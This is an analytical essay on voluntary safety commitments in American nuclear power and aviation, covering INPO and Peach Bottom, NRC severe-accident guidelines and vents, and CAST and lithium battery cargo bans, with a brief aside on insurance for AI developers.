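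Six General Electric engineers, rather than either inspectorate, discovered the problem that closed the plant. The company had hired them late in 1986, one for each shift, to make the control room more professional, and the operators resented them. The engineers told the company's management how the operators behaved and, when that achieved nothing, went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. It would not allow either reactor to restart until the company produced a detailed plan for running them safely.

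INPO had given Peach Bottom its lowest grade almost fifteen months before the shutdown. Its evaluators had detected the bad management, though not the operators sleeping on duty, and had repeatedly told the chief executive about it. INPO's sanction was too weak, and the NRC's fine had been little more effective. The insurer, NEIL, had been entitled to the evaluation reports since 1984, but Pate's long chronology does not mention any action by NEIL before the shutdown.

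After the shutdown INPO became much more forceful. It set up a panel of five people from the industry, at Everett's request, to advise on the recovery. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without reviewing it properly with the panel. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The company maintained that the trouble was confined to the plant, and pointed to its other station, Limerick, which had done well. INPO evaluated Peach Bottom again in September and returned its rating to 5. At the exit meeting Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

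In December INPO asked to see the company's own investigation into the sleeping. The company refused, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. The file was seven inches thick and had no summary or conclusions. Witnesses described one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep, and others when licensed operators played video games or fought with rubber bands and balls of paper.

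Pate then wrote to the board on 11 January 1988. He called the staff's conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed head office, where nobody appeared to have lost a job over it. He recommended bringing in managers from outside, since the existing managers would behave the same way in new positions. He also asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, to the other utilities that owned part of Peach Bottom, and to the chairman of the NRC.

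Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January, with a cover letter accepting full responsibility on behalf of senior management. He resigned five days later, according to TMIA (2019), a local group that campaigns on nuclear safety. By September, when a Pennsylvania public utility commissioner wrote to the NRC about the plant (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988), the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette. The NRC had also penalized some employees and given the company the largest fine ever imposed on a utility, as NRC (1988) confirmed to the same commissioner.

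The timing of the clear-out at head office supports crediting INPO, but its diagnosis was urgent because the NRC had ordered the reactors shut down. They had been idle for ten months by then, and the NRC had publicly rejected the company's explanation in September. A board that ignored Pate would still have needed the NRC's consent to restart. INPO's letter gave the directors a detailed diagnosis from people who knew how to run reactors, and it was harder to dismiss because those people came from the industry.

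### What improved, and why

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. By 2010 they had been running more than 90% of the time for three years. Ellis summarises the operational and safety results as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th" but does not label the figures. The first pair evidently refers to the same rise in running time. The second probably means that the typical reactor went from seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 to none.

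The NRC has more precise figures for the years since 2000. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reports that the average number of emergency shutdowns per year since 2020 is roughly half that of 2000 to 2004, despite a slight recent rise. The number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that make serious damage to a reactor more likely) has fallen by about 60%. Thirteen reactors closed in the period and four started or restarted, but King found much the same trends per reactor.

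So the plants run better and break down less often. INPO's contribution is much harder to measure because every operator joined, leaving no American plants outside it for comparison.

Federal regulation is the obvious rival explanation. After the accident the NRC made many reforms, including setting up a separate enforcement office. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the NRC along with INPO, even though the association might be expected to favour the industry's own body. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more rules and stricter enforcement after 1979, followed by pressure on the regulator from a Republican Congress in the 1990s.

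An increase in federal inspection cannot have caused the later gains, though. The NRC's standard programme took about 2,165 hours a year per site in 2000 and 2,012 hours by 2025, while precursors fell by more than half. A steady level of inspection may still have been necessary for that improvement.

Operators also learned from experience, replacing equipment, improving maintenance, and removing weak points where a single failure could disable a system. King lists changes of this kind as reasons for the improvement since 2000. INPO deserves part of the credit for this learning, since spreading lessons between plants is one of its main jobs, but a company that owns a reactor for thirty years would learn a good deal without it.

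Ownership also changed from the late 1990s, when many utilities sold reactors to companies that ran several and could move good managers and methods between plants. Some of these companies sold their electricity at market prices and lost revenue each day a reactor stood idle, so they had good reason to prevent breakdowns regardless of INPO's opinion of them. The sales came too late to explain improvements in the 1980s, but they could account for some of the later ones.

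Operators also gave up less by joining INPO than their spending suggests. They paid dues, lent staff and spent heavily on repairs, but in return their plants' output rose by half. A safety standard that raises output is far easier to keep than a promise to stop work, so INPO's long life is weak evidence that firms will keep commitments that only cost them money.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In the autumn of 2001, more than twenty years after INPO began its inspections, NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down for a check. Senior officials held the order back, according to ProPublica's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Help With the Fine Print*. When workers examined the reactor in February 2002, they found that leaking fluid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel of the reactor vessel's head,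 leaving only a pencil-thin layer of stainless steel to hold in the radioactive coolant.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed largely to spare the owner the expense. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed this and said they had adequate technical grounds for waiting.

That argument concerns the regulator, but Davis-Besse also counts against INPO. Corrosion on this scale takes years, and the operator, its peers and the NRC all had chances to find it. INPO's confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether its evaluators missed the signs or warned the owner without result, but either would be a failure. The two inspectorates are supposed to catch each other's mistakes, and both left a dangerous reactor running. Ellis himself says self-regulation is neither perfect nor sufficient.

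### Whether another industry could copy it

In his talk, Ellis gave several reasons why INPO's success "can't" be replicated, as the subtitle puts it. Utilities served separate regions and competed less than most firms, though he noted that this was changing. They also used essentially identical technology and had few secrets or patents to protect. An engineer from one utility could therefore spend two weeks in another's control room without either company losing customers. In addition, a single accident had transformed the whole industry at once.

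Decker and Rauhut give some evidence that INPO is hard to copy even within the nuclear industry. After Chernobyl in 1986, operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to carry out similar reviews, but Decker and Rauhut judge its audits less compelling than INPO's. The association's members had a worse accident to motivate them, but they ran several types of reactor and had no common regulator or insurer.

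The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, as quoted by Ellis, wanted the oil and gas industry to set up a private organisation to adopt and enforce standards of excellence. Several nuclear executives agreed that at least parts of the nuclear industry's model would transfer. Morris thought such a body would have spread lessons about well pressure and drilling practice long before the accident. While the inquiry was still under way, Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said any new body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, and the Peach Bottom case supports his view.

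Writers on AI have taken more interest in the insurer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could make the leading AI developers safer, under narrow conditions. He starts from the reasons a developer might take too little care:

- It may lack the money to pay for a catastrophe, in which case it has little reason to worry about damage beyond what it owns.
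- It is racing for market share.
- An "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt every developer's reputation, but the one that caused it would bear only part of that loss.

Insurance can make this worse, since a firm with cover has less to lose from an accident. It helps only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices reduce the danger by more than the cover increases it. Trout thinks this is most likely when a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, covers a few large developers against catastrophes. Insurers competing for customers have sometimes charged too little for risk or accepted token precautions. A mutual's members pay for each other's disasters, so they have reason to want strict inspections.

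Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund his study. He does not expect such an insurer to appear unprompted, so he wants a law that obliges developers to buy the cover and bars each of them from setting up a captive insurer for its own risk alone. His plan would therefore use a binding rule to recreate the mutual dependence that reactor operators already had. NEIL is also a less encouraging precedent than it seems, because it could require INPO's reports on Peach Bottom, but that alone did not make Philadelphia Electric change its practices.

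### Fewer federal inspections after 2025

INPO has never replaced the NRC, but the NRC relies on it for some things. Ellis says the regulator shares its burden by accepting INPO's accreditation of training programmes. The NRC had not revised the memorandum of agreement between the two organisations when it overhauled its own inspections in March 2026, so its formal reliance on INPO has not changed. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records the commissioners' instruction to revisit the agreement only after a wider assessment, due in December 2028.

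In practice it is likely to grow. In 2025 the NRC told inspectors to carry out the minimum number of checks instead of the average. The commissioners then approved larger reductions, and the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the combined cut in routine inspection hours at 38%. That would leave about 1,250 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports a 50% cut in security inspections. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 plants will also run their own drills against armed attack, with the NRC observing.

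The NRC justifies the cuts by citing the industry's better record, a 2024 law and an executive order by President Trump. It will keep at least two resident inspectors at each plant and can restore inspections if safety declines. But its staff recommended spending fewer hours checking for corrosion by boric acid, which ate through the steel at Davis-Besse.

Nilsen writes that the reductions open the door to more self-policing. One NRC employee told her that federal inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Japan, where the operator's "self-inspections" overlooked safety problems before the 2011 Fukushima meltdown. The comparison is imperfect, because INPO's evaluators come from other companies and have their own reasons to be strict. But they cannot close a reactor, and the company that ran Peach Bottom changed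 only after the NRC shut the plant. The NRC has also previously let operators adopt guidelines for severe accidents voluntarily, with no outside body enforcing them.

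## Nuclear power: severe-accident measures left to voluntary commitment

American reactor operators also made two safety commitments on severe accidents that the NRC accepted in place of rules. Federal inspectors did not routinely check one of them for about a decade, whereas INPO's evaluators kept visiting the plants they graded. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2* defines a severe accident as an event far beyond what the plant's designers planned for, which defeats the expected means of cooling or controlling the reactor and seriously damages its core.

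### The guidelines and the vents

Every plant has emergency operating procedures for its control room, but these typically stop being useful once the core has lost its cooling. Severe accident management guidelines apply from then on. Decisions pass to engineers in a technical support centre, who advise the operators and, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), weigh the inevitable trade-offs. Before licensing operators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests them on the emergency procedures but not on the guidelines.

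The second commitment concerns reactors with a Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the reactor fails. A Mark I has about one-sixth the volume of the large containments at many other plants, so pressure inside it rises quickly. High pressure can break the containment and prevent low-pressure pumps from getting water to the fuel. Operators can relieve the pressure by letting gas out through the wetwell, a chamber with a pool of water that traps some of the radioactive material. Older plants would have vented through ducts too weak for the pressure, which could have cut workers off from vital equipment. A hardened vent is a pipe strong enough to carry the gas safely outside.

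The guidelines matter partly because using a vent is complicated. Pumping water into the containment helps stop molten fuel from burning through its wall. But too much water floods the wetwell vent, and the engineers then have to find another way to lower the pressure.

### How the commitments replaced rules

In September 1989 the NRC wrote to the owners of all Mark I reactors, strongly encouraging them to install hardened vents. The letter, NRC's *Installation of a Hardened Wetwell Vent* (1989), estimated that reliable venting would make a meltdown about ten times less likely in accidents where a plant lost its long-term means of removing heat. The NRC assumed a cost of $750,000 per plant unless the owner supplied its own estimate.

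An owner that volunteered to install a vent only had to send the NRC a schedule. If an owner declined, the NRC's staff would analyse whether the benefits of a vent at that plant justified the cost and, if so, order the owner to install one.

An NRC task force formed after the Fukushima accident found that every Mark I plant had eventually installed a hardened vent. The NRC left the question to individual plant studies for the eight American reactors with the slightly larger Mark II containment, and only three of those had hardened vents by 2011. The threat of an order probably accounts for some of that difference, though Mark II owners could argue that their larger containments made a vent less urgent.

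The guidelines came about more gradually. The NRC encouraged operators to write them in 1990, and the industry began a joint programme that year. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2015), Chairman Stephen Burns dated the agency's acceptance of the industry's approach to 1994, while Commissioner Jeff Baran cited a letter of January 1995. By Baran's account, the NRC accepted the industry's voluntary commitment "in lieu of pursuing regulatory requirements".

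Operators committed in writing during 1995 to adopt severe-accident guidelines, and every plant had them by the end of 1998. The NRC looked at a selection of plants in the late 1990s and was satisfied. In 2000 it introduced a new inspection programme, but its staff left out regular checks on the guidelines because the guidelines were voluntary.

### What the NRC thought it could enforce

The NRC had considered this problem only a year earlier. Travers (1999), in *The Use by Industry of Voluntary Initiatives in the Regulatory Process*, set out when a commitment could replace a rule. William Travers was the agency's senior staff official, and his answer depended on why the measure was needed:

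- If a measure was necessary for "adequate protection", the basic level of safety that the NRC must ensure, a voluntary commitment was not enough.
- If it would help plants meet an existing requirement, or would improve safety substantially at a justifiable cost, a commitment could take the place of new regulation.

Travers expected commitments to save both sides time and money. He was less sure what the NRC could do if an operator broke one. He listed several legal provisions that might apply, but his staff still had to work out whether commitments were enforceable. He also warned that the NRC would have to show that an operator's failure to keep a commitment affected safety, whereas with a rule it would only have to show a violation.

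All five commissioners approved the paper, but NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) shows that three of them were uneasy about enforcement. Chairman Shirley Jackson pointed out that staff papers proposed different remedies for a broken commitment, and that the paper on the new oversight programme did not mention the subject. She also asked what the NRC would do about plants that never made the commitment. Commissioner Merrifield wrote that the policy could work only if the NRC responded credibly when operators broke their commitments.

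NEI, the trade association, took a stricter position than the NRC. According to Travers's summary of a 1998 public meeting, NEI's representative said that a voluntary initiative should never replace a rule that was needed for adequate protection or that passed the cost-benefit test. Participants also said that the industry could not control an operator that backed out, and that this was a matter between the operator and the NRC. When the NRC stopped checking, it was therefore the only body that could hold operators to the guidelines.

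### What inspectors found in 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC's task force wanted to know whether American plants were ready for something similar, so the agency told its resident inspectors at every plant to check the guidelines. They covered all 104 operating reactors and finished on 27 May, four weeks after the NRC (2011) issued the instruction. The NRC published these results in June:

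| Finding | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Had guidelines | 100% |
| Kept them in the technical support centre | 97% |
| Gave staff initial training | 92% |
| Kept them in the control room | 89% |
| Kept them in the emergency operations facility | 71% |
| Included them in periodic emergency drills | 61% |
| Included them in procedures for periodic review | 42% |

Operators had mostly completed one-time tasks, such as writing the guidelines and giving staff their initial training, but they were much worse at work that has to be repeated. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports from the same survey that 77% of plants retrained staff periodically and 75% updated the guidelines when the plant was modified. Some of its figures differ slightly from the NRC's. Dave Lochbaum, a critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had earlier taught the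 agency's inspectors about the guidelines.

Baran's vote describes some of the worst sites. One had not revised its conditions for using the guidelines since 1998, despite changes that directly affected them, such as increases in the reactor's power. At another, eight of the 33 people in the emergency organisation were not qualified on the guidelines, and two of the four site emergency directors had no training in them. A third had never fully adopted even the original guidelines from the 1990s and had held no drill since 1998. Lochbaum adds Watts Bar in Tennessee, where the guidelines called for staff to prevent a hydrogen explosion by switching on equipment that the owner no longer maintained and planned to remove.

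The NRC's overall judgement was milder. According to its *Summary of Observations*, no single observation was a significant safety issue, and staff generally appeared properly trained. The task force did not conclude that the guidelines would have failed in an accident.

The survey is good evidence that many operators neglected the guidelines, but it is less clear how much of this neglect was a decline from earlier practice. The earlier checks covered only some plants, so there is no full set of 1998 figures to compare with 2011. Some operators may have let good practices lapse, while others, like the third site, had never fully implemented the guidelines.

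The inspectors attributed the inconsistency to the voluntary nature of the programme. That is plausible, though operators also neglect compulsory duties, as the staff who slept on duty at Peach Bottom did. INPO's evaluations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they covered the guidelines in these years. The lack of federal inspection clearly allowed a site to go thirteen years without a drill before the NRC acted on it.

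No American plant has needed the guidelines, so nobody knows how much harm the neglect would have done. Lochbaum notes that the staff at Fukushima had such guidelines and still could not prevent three meltdowns, which suggests that even well-maintained guidelines have limits when a plant has lost all its power.

### Vents become compulsory

Fukushima provided much more direct evidence about the vents. The Japanese reactors also had Mark I containments, and their operators needed electricity and compressed air to open the vent valves. The tsunami had knocked out both, and high radiation kept workers from reaching the equipment. The delay in venting kept operators from getting water into the reactors early enough. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel then leaked into the reactor buildings and exploded.

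Many American vents used similar valves. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012) reported a "wide variance" in the vents' reliability. The task force had found that some depended on mains power and others on batteries or compressed air, and that some had a disk designed to burst under pressure. The owners had installed the vents as promised, but the NRC had never required them to work in a prolonged blackout.

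The NRC was aware of the problem in 1989, when it asked owners in a letter what it would cost to build a vent that did not need mains power. Only owners that declined to volunteer had to answer, so those that volunteered avoided both the threatened order and a question about the weakness that proved so serious at Fukushima.

The NRC normally has to satisfy its backfit rule before imposing a new requirement on an existing plant. The rule protects operators from constant and expensive changes. If adequate protection requires the change, the NRC can order it without a cost-benefit analysis. Otherwise it has to show that the change would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justifies the cost.

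The agency used both routes for the vents. In March 2012 it ordered reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments to have reliable vents to help prevent a meltdown, treating this as a matter of adequate protection. Power Magazine's *NRC Orders Venting Systems Improvements, Probes Foreign Ownership* puts the number of reactors at 31. In June 2013 the agency replaced that order with one that also required the vents to work after the core has melted, when they face greater heat, pressure and radiation.

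The NRC justified that addition under the cost-benefit test. According to its *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013), the agency considered estimated costs and benefits together with factors it had not quantified, including uncertainty about how severe accidents develop and the high chance that these containments would fail if the core melted. It set final deadlines of June 2018 for the wetwell vents and June 2019 for further measures covering the drywell, the part of the containment around the reactor.

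The NRC made the vents compulsory more than 22 years after it first asked for them, and only after similar equipment had failed in another country.

### The vote against requiring the guidelines

In July 2011 the task force recommended making the guidelines compulsory as well. It considered them as important in an emergency as the procedures the NRC already required, and in its report it called the existing mix of rules and voluntary initiatives a "patchwork". The staff sent the commissioners a draft rule in April 2015. That summer, three of the four commissioners who voted, Burns, Kristine Svinicki and William Ostendorff, rejected the part about the guidelines.

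Their case began with the 1999 policy. Ostendorff argued that the guidelines were not necessary for adequate protection, so the industry could keep them as a voluntary initiative. The NRC could require them only if they passed the cost-benefit test, which looked unlikely from the staff's figures. For people near a plant, the risk of dying from cancer because of a severe accident was already well below one-thousandth of the risk of dying from cancer from other causes. Reducing it further could produce only a small measurable benefit.

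The staff had filled the gap with arguments about defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection in case one fails. Svinicki objected that relying on unmeasured benefits could justify any safety requirement, and called it "a thumb on the scale". Burns accepted that defence in depth could count, but did not think that making a voluntary programme mandatory added enough of it. He also considered the survey out of date, because operators had corrected the problems and improved the guidelines since 2011. The industry had offered new written commitments, and both Burns and Ostendorff wanted the NRC to check compliance through periodic inspections.

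Baran dissented because he thought earlier voluntary programmes had too poor a record to give the NRC confidence in another. In 2012 the agency had ordered plants to obtain portable emergency equipment as a matter of adequate protection, and he saw little sense in requiring the equipment but not the guidelines for using it once the core was damaged.

Baran also disputed the staff's calculations. The staff had no risk study that measured the benefits of the guidelines, so it used figures from work on Mark I and Mark II reactors that left out some kinds of accident. The NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety agreed that those figures could not support broad conclusions about the whole fleet. Baran believed that benefits the staff could not measure should still count, as they had for the vents in 2013.

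The majority had some grounds for treating the two measures differently. Vents had visibly failed at Fukushima, and Mark I containments had a known weakness. The commissioners had also recently told the staff to consider unmeasured benefits only in limited cases. But the evidence of neglect was much stronger for the guidelines than for the vents, which owners had at least installed.

NEI told the commissioners that the rule would not require operators to do more than they already did, and Baran concluded that it would add almost no cost. But if operators would keep excellent guidelines anyway, the rule would also achieve almost nothing. It would mainly protect against future neglect, so the decision should have depended largely on how likely operators were to neglect the guidelines again.

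The 2011 survey seems more informative on that question than the improvements Burns cited, because it showed what operators had done when nobody was checking. They made the later improvements in the four years after a major accident, while the NRC was paying close attention and a rule was under discussion. The majority's best answer was that this time the NRC would inspect the measures.

### Inspections without a rule

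That November, the NRC (2015) published a proposed rule covering drills, training and coordination for accidents beyond a plant's design, but it left the guidelines themselves voluntary. The final rule, which the commissioners approved 3 to 2 on 24 January 2019, also left them voluntary, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

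Meanwhile, every operator had sent the NRC a letter committing to maintain the guidelines. According to Lochbaum, the operators accept periodic inspections in these letters but state that the NRC will not review or approve the strategies. Inspectors can therefore check whether a plant keeps its guidelines current, but they have less authority to judge whether the guidelines would work.

Lochbaum doubts that inspections will achieve much, arguing that inspectors have no performance to judge if no rule requires training or drills. This goes a little too far, since the NRC issued findings against four sites after the 2011 survey for failing to meet their voluntary commitments, although it graded all of the findings "green", the least serious level. Ostendorff conceded that the NRC could not directly enforce a voluntary initiative, but said it could issue a notice of deviation to an operator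 that broke a formal commitment.

The arrangement is better than the one that failed after 2000 because operators now expect inspectors to look at the guidelines, but it depends on the NRC continuing to send inspectors. The NRC is now cutting back the oversight programme that includes these checks, and a check on a voluntary commitment is easier to drop than one on a binding rule. The NRC used that reasoning when it stopped inspecting the guidelines in 2000.

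## Airlines: joint safety targets and the refusal of lithium battery cargo

American airlines have mostly made safety promises on top of rules, whereas the NRC let reactor operators make promises in place of them. The aviation industry asked for its first federal rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's regulator, recounts in its *Brief History* that aviation leaders thought the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential until the federal government improved safety standards. At their urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which President Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926. Under the Act, according to the FAA, the Secretary of Commerce licensed pilots, certified aircraft as airworthy and investigated accidents.

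An American airline that joins a voluntary scheme is already under binding rules, and the FAA can take away its right to operate. Since 1997 airlines have worked with the FAA on a programme to prevent accidents. In 2015 several of them also refused to carry lithium battery cargo, which was legal and profitable and which the FAA had no power to ban.

### A target of 80% in ten years

In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years, and wanted government and industry to pursue it together. Robert Matthews, an FAA safety analyst who took part in the response to the accidents, described it in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine (2007).

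Christopher Hart, vice chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gave a further reason for urgency in *Transferability of Successful Aviation Risk Management Processes?* (Hart, 2011). The accident rate was low but had stopped falling, and forecasters expected traffic to double within 15 to 20 years. At a constant rate, the number of fatal accidents would double too, and the public pays attention to that number.

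The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded that year, brought together manufacturers, airlines, unions and government agencies. Unlike INPO, the reactor operators' inspectorate, it includes the regulator, and government and industry each supply a co-chair. Participation is voluntary. Each member sends senior officials who can commit it to specific actions, and the other members expect it to carry out what CAST agrees.

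### From ten crashes to a cockpit warning

CAST started with the types of accident that killed the most people. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew of a working aircraft flies it into the ground or water without realising the danger. Matthews sets out how CAST dealt with it:

1. A team of analysts took ten well-documented crash reports from several countries and wrote out the chain of events in each. They noted what people had done wrong or failed to do, including some problems that the original reports did not mention.
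2. The analysts proposed remedies for each problem and scored them for effectiveness against this type of accident. They ended up with 106.
3. A second team asked whether each remedy was technically possible, whether anybody could pay for it, and whether it would work in daily operations and in the time available. The team also asked whether it could go ahead without a lengthy regulatory process and whether the public would accept it.
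4. The best remedies became eight projects, each with a plan that stated who would do what, by when and at what cost.
5. A permanent measurement team, which CAST added later, ranked the projects for different types of accident against each other. It scored past accidents for severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each one. It also tracked whether members carried the projects out.

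The best-known remedy is the terrain awareness and warning system, which alerts pilots who are flying too close to the ground. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) lists it among the technologies that have virtually eliminated these crashes in American commercial passenger flying. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system had ever crashed this way. But federal rules eventually required the equipment, so airlines did not adopt it purely by choice.

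CAST made agreement easier by screening out remedies that were hard to finance or needed a long rule-making, but this also excluded the measures airlines would have resisted most. Hart told his audience of insurers that risk reduction is usually a "non-starter" if it hurts productivity. CAST's members contributed money and staff time but did not agree to fly less.

They also expected to get the money back. CAST put the cost of its plan at $540 million over 13 years, shared between government and industry. It estimated that the risk of accidents cost airlines an average of $90 a flight and that the plan would reduce this to $32, saving more than $670 million a year, about sixteen times the plan's average annual cost. These are CAST's own estimates, but even if they overstate the savings several times over, an airline had little reason to abandon the plan.

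CAST's main contribution therefore seems to have been information. A single airline has too few crashes to learn from, and could not easily have worked out which of 106 remedies to pay for. Providing that information is much easier than persuading firms to give up something they want to keep.

The FAA expects airlines to assess the risks that CAST identifies, and an FAA inspector may put an airline that has not done so under closer surveillance.

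### How far the accident rate fell

There are at least three figures for the result, and they measure different things.

| Source | What fell | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Fatal accident rate | 1997–2007 | 65% |
| Flight Safety Foundation | Risk of fatal accidents, as CAST estimated it | To September 2007 | 73% |
| FAA | Fatality risk in commercial aviation | 1998–2008 | 83% |

The commission's target concerned the fatal accident rate, so Hart's figure is the closest match, and by that measure the industry fell short. The FAA's figure presumably also depends on how many people die in each accident. CAST's 73% is its measurement team's estimate of how much of the risk in past accidents CAST's projects had removed. All three figures still describe a large improvement in airline safety, which was already very good.

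CAST's share of the improvement is harder to determine. The *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, attributes the whole 83% to CAST's measures. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The FAA's account is more believable, partly because the agency helped found CAST and might have been expected to claim more for it.

Chance may also have played a part. The programme began just after an unusually bad run of accidents, and a bad run is often followed by a better one anyway. But Hart observed that the accident rate had stopped falling, which suggests that it was unlikely to improve much without a change of approach. As with INPO, almost the whole industry took part, so there is no comparable group of airlines outside the programme.

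### Why people who report errors need protection

As accidents became rarer, CAST turned to incidents that had nearly become accidents. Often only the people involved know about these, and according to Hart, they keep quiet for fear of public disclosure, punishment by their employer or the regulator, criminal charges and lawsuits. CAST's members are potential co-defendants, which is one reason they cannot share another member's sensitive data without its consent.

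Regulators and firms face a problem like that of two firms deciding whether to race. *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships* (Mills, 2010) describes a regulator that can be strict or cooperative and a firm that can hide its violations or report them. Both sides save the most when the regulator cooperates and the firm reports. But the firm fears being penalized for what it reports, and the regulator fears that firms will exploit its leniency.

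The FAA's answer was to promise milder treatment in exchange for information, through three programmes that Mills studied:

- Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report hazards confidentially to NASA, the space agency, instead of to the FAA. Those who meet the conditions escape a penalty.
- Since 1990, airlines that disclose systemic problems, and work out a full remedy with their local FAA office, have faced reduced enforcement.
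- Since 1997, employees have been able to report safety problems without the FAA or their employer using the report to punish them. The FAA, the airline and the union sign an agreement to this effect.

In 2017, an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower and reported the landing. The pilots told the FAA they had seen only taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so other crews could have made the same mistake. If the pilots had expected to lose their licences, they would have had a strong reason to say less.

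Reports also helped to correct false terrain warnings. The system sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and pilots were starting to take its alerts less seriously. Analysts used data from the voluntary programmes to find what caused the problem, CAST devised two remedies, and pilots then reported fewer false alarms. An inspector checking that each aircraft had a working system would probably have missed the problem.

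Despite this protection, the FAA still takes legal action over intentional recklessness, flagrant violations and refusals to put things right. Mills argues that voluntary programmes should complement enforcement, not replace it. As a warning, he cites a programme that let investment banks choose whether to accept supervision by the American securities regulator. In 2008, during the financial crisis, the regulator's chairman concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

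Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Air Freight News reported that the NTSB was preparing to criticise the FAA for failing to act on earlier near misses. According to an ICAO presentation, CAST's second target was to halve the fatality risk between 2010 and 2025, so the crash came in the target's last year.

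### The method becomes a rule

The FAA eventually made part of this approach compulsory. Safety management systems, which began as a voluntary programme, are procedures an airline uses to look for hazards in its own operations, assess the risks, act on them and check whether the action worked. In 2015 the FAA required every scheduled US airline to have such a system by March 2018, and all 70 met the deadline. It has since extended the requirement to other aviation businesses.

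The rule requires an airline to name an executive accountable for safety and to let employees report concerns confidentially. It does not list the hazards to look for. If an aircraft's tail strikes the runway on take-off, for instance, the airline has to find out why. It might discover that passengers were sitting too far back, and change how its cabin crew check the seating.

The rule codifies a method, and airlines still adopt many of CAST's particular remedies voluntarily. But inspectors can enforce the rule by checking whether an airline's system has considered the risks that CAST identified. The NRC's inspectors had no such rule to enforce when they looked at the severe-accident guidelines. By 2007 China had gone further than the United States in one respect, by writing many of CAST's recommendations directly into its aviation regulations.

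### Fires that the extinguishers could not stop

Airlines had no comparable body to decide what to do about lithium-ion batteries, the rechargeable kind in phones and laptops. A damaged or defective battery can short-circuit and keep getting hotter, and the heat can make the batteries beside it overheat too. Fires destroyed three cargo aircraft between 2006 and 2011, and EASA, the European regulator, judged in *Transport of Lithium Batteries as Cargo by Air* (2015) that lithium batteries may have caused or contributed to the fires. One was a UPS Boeing 747 that crashed after leaving Dubai in September 2010 with 81,000 batteries on board. According to Insurance Journal's *Airlines Banning Bulk Shipments of Lithium Rechargeable Batteries* (2015), the smoke was so thick that the crew could not see their instruments.

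The FAA then tested what would happen if a single battery overheated in a cargo hold. Its engineers filled a container with about 5,000 batteries and used a heater to simulate the overheating, according to the BBC's *Safety worries lead US airline to ban battery shipments*. The overheating spread, and several tests ended in explosions that blew the doors off containers.

Passenger aircraft carry halon, a gas that suppresses fires in the hold. Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015) reports that halon puts out the flames of a lithium battery fire, but the batteries keep overheating and give off hydrogen and other explosive gases. If these gases explode, they can knock panels off the walls of the hold, which lets the halon escape and leaves nothing to suppress the fire.

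### The airlines refuse the cargo

United acted first, with a partial ban. The pilots' union took the test results to the airline and met jointly with specialists from United, Airbus and Boeing. On 1 December 2014, ALPA (2014) told its members that United would no longer carry bulk shipments of the batteries inside closed cargo containers. Delta stopped carrying bulk shipments altogether on 1 February 2015, and United did the same in early March.

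American Airlines stopped accepting some kinds of lithium battery shipment on 23 February. It still accepted small packages grouped in one container, which CBS News' *Airlines stop accepting rechargeable battery shipments* called a greater safety concern because such a container often holds tens of thousands of batteries. At least 18 airlines worldwide were refusing at least some lithium battery cargo by May, and nearly 30 by October.

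International standards allowed these shipments, and investigators had not yet attributed a cargo fire on any passenger airline to lithium batteries. PBS's *2 airlines ban rechargeable batteries cargo* reports that Delta cited the government tests and the concerns of its pilots and flight attendants. Each refusal put pressure on the remaining airlines, which risked looking indifferent to safety.

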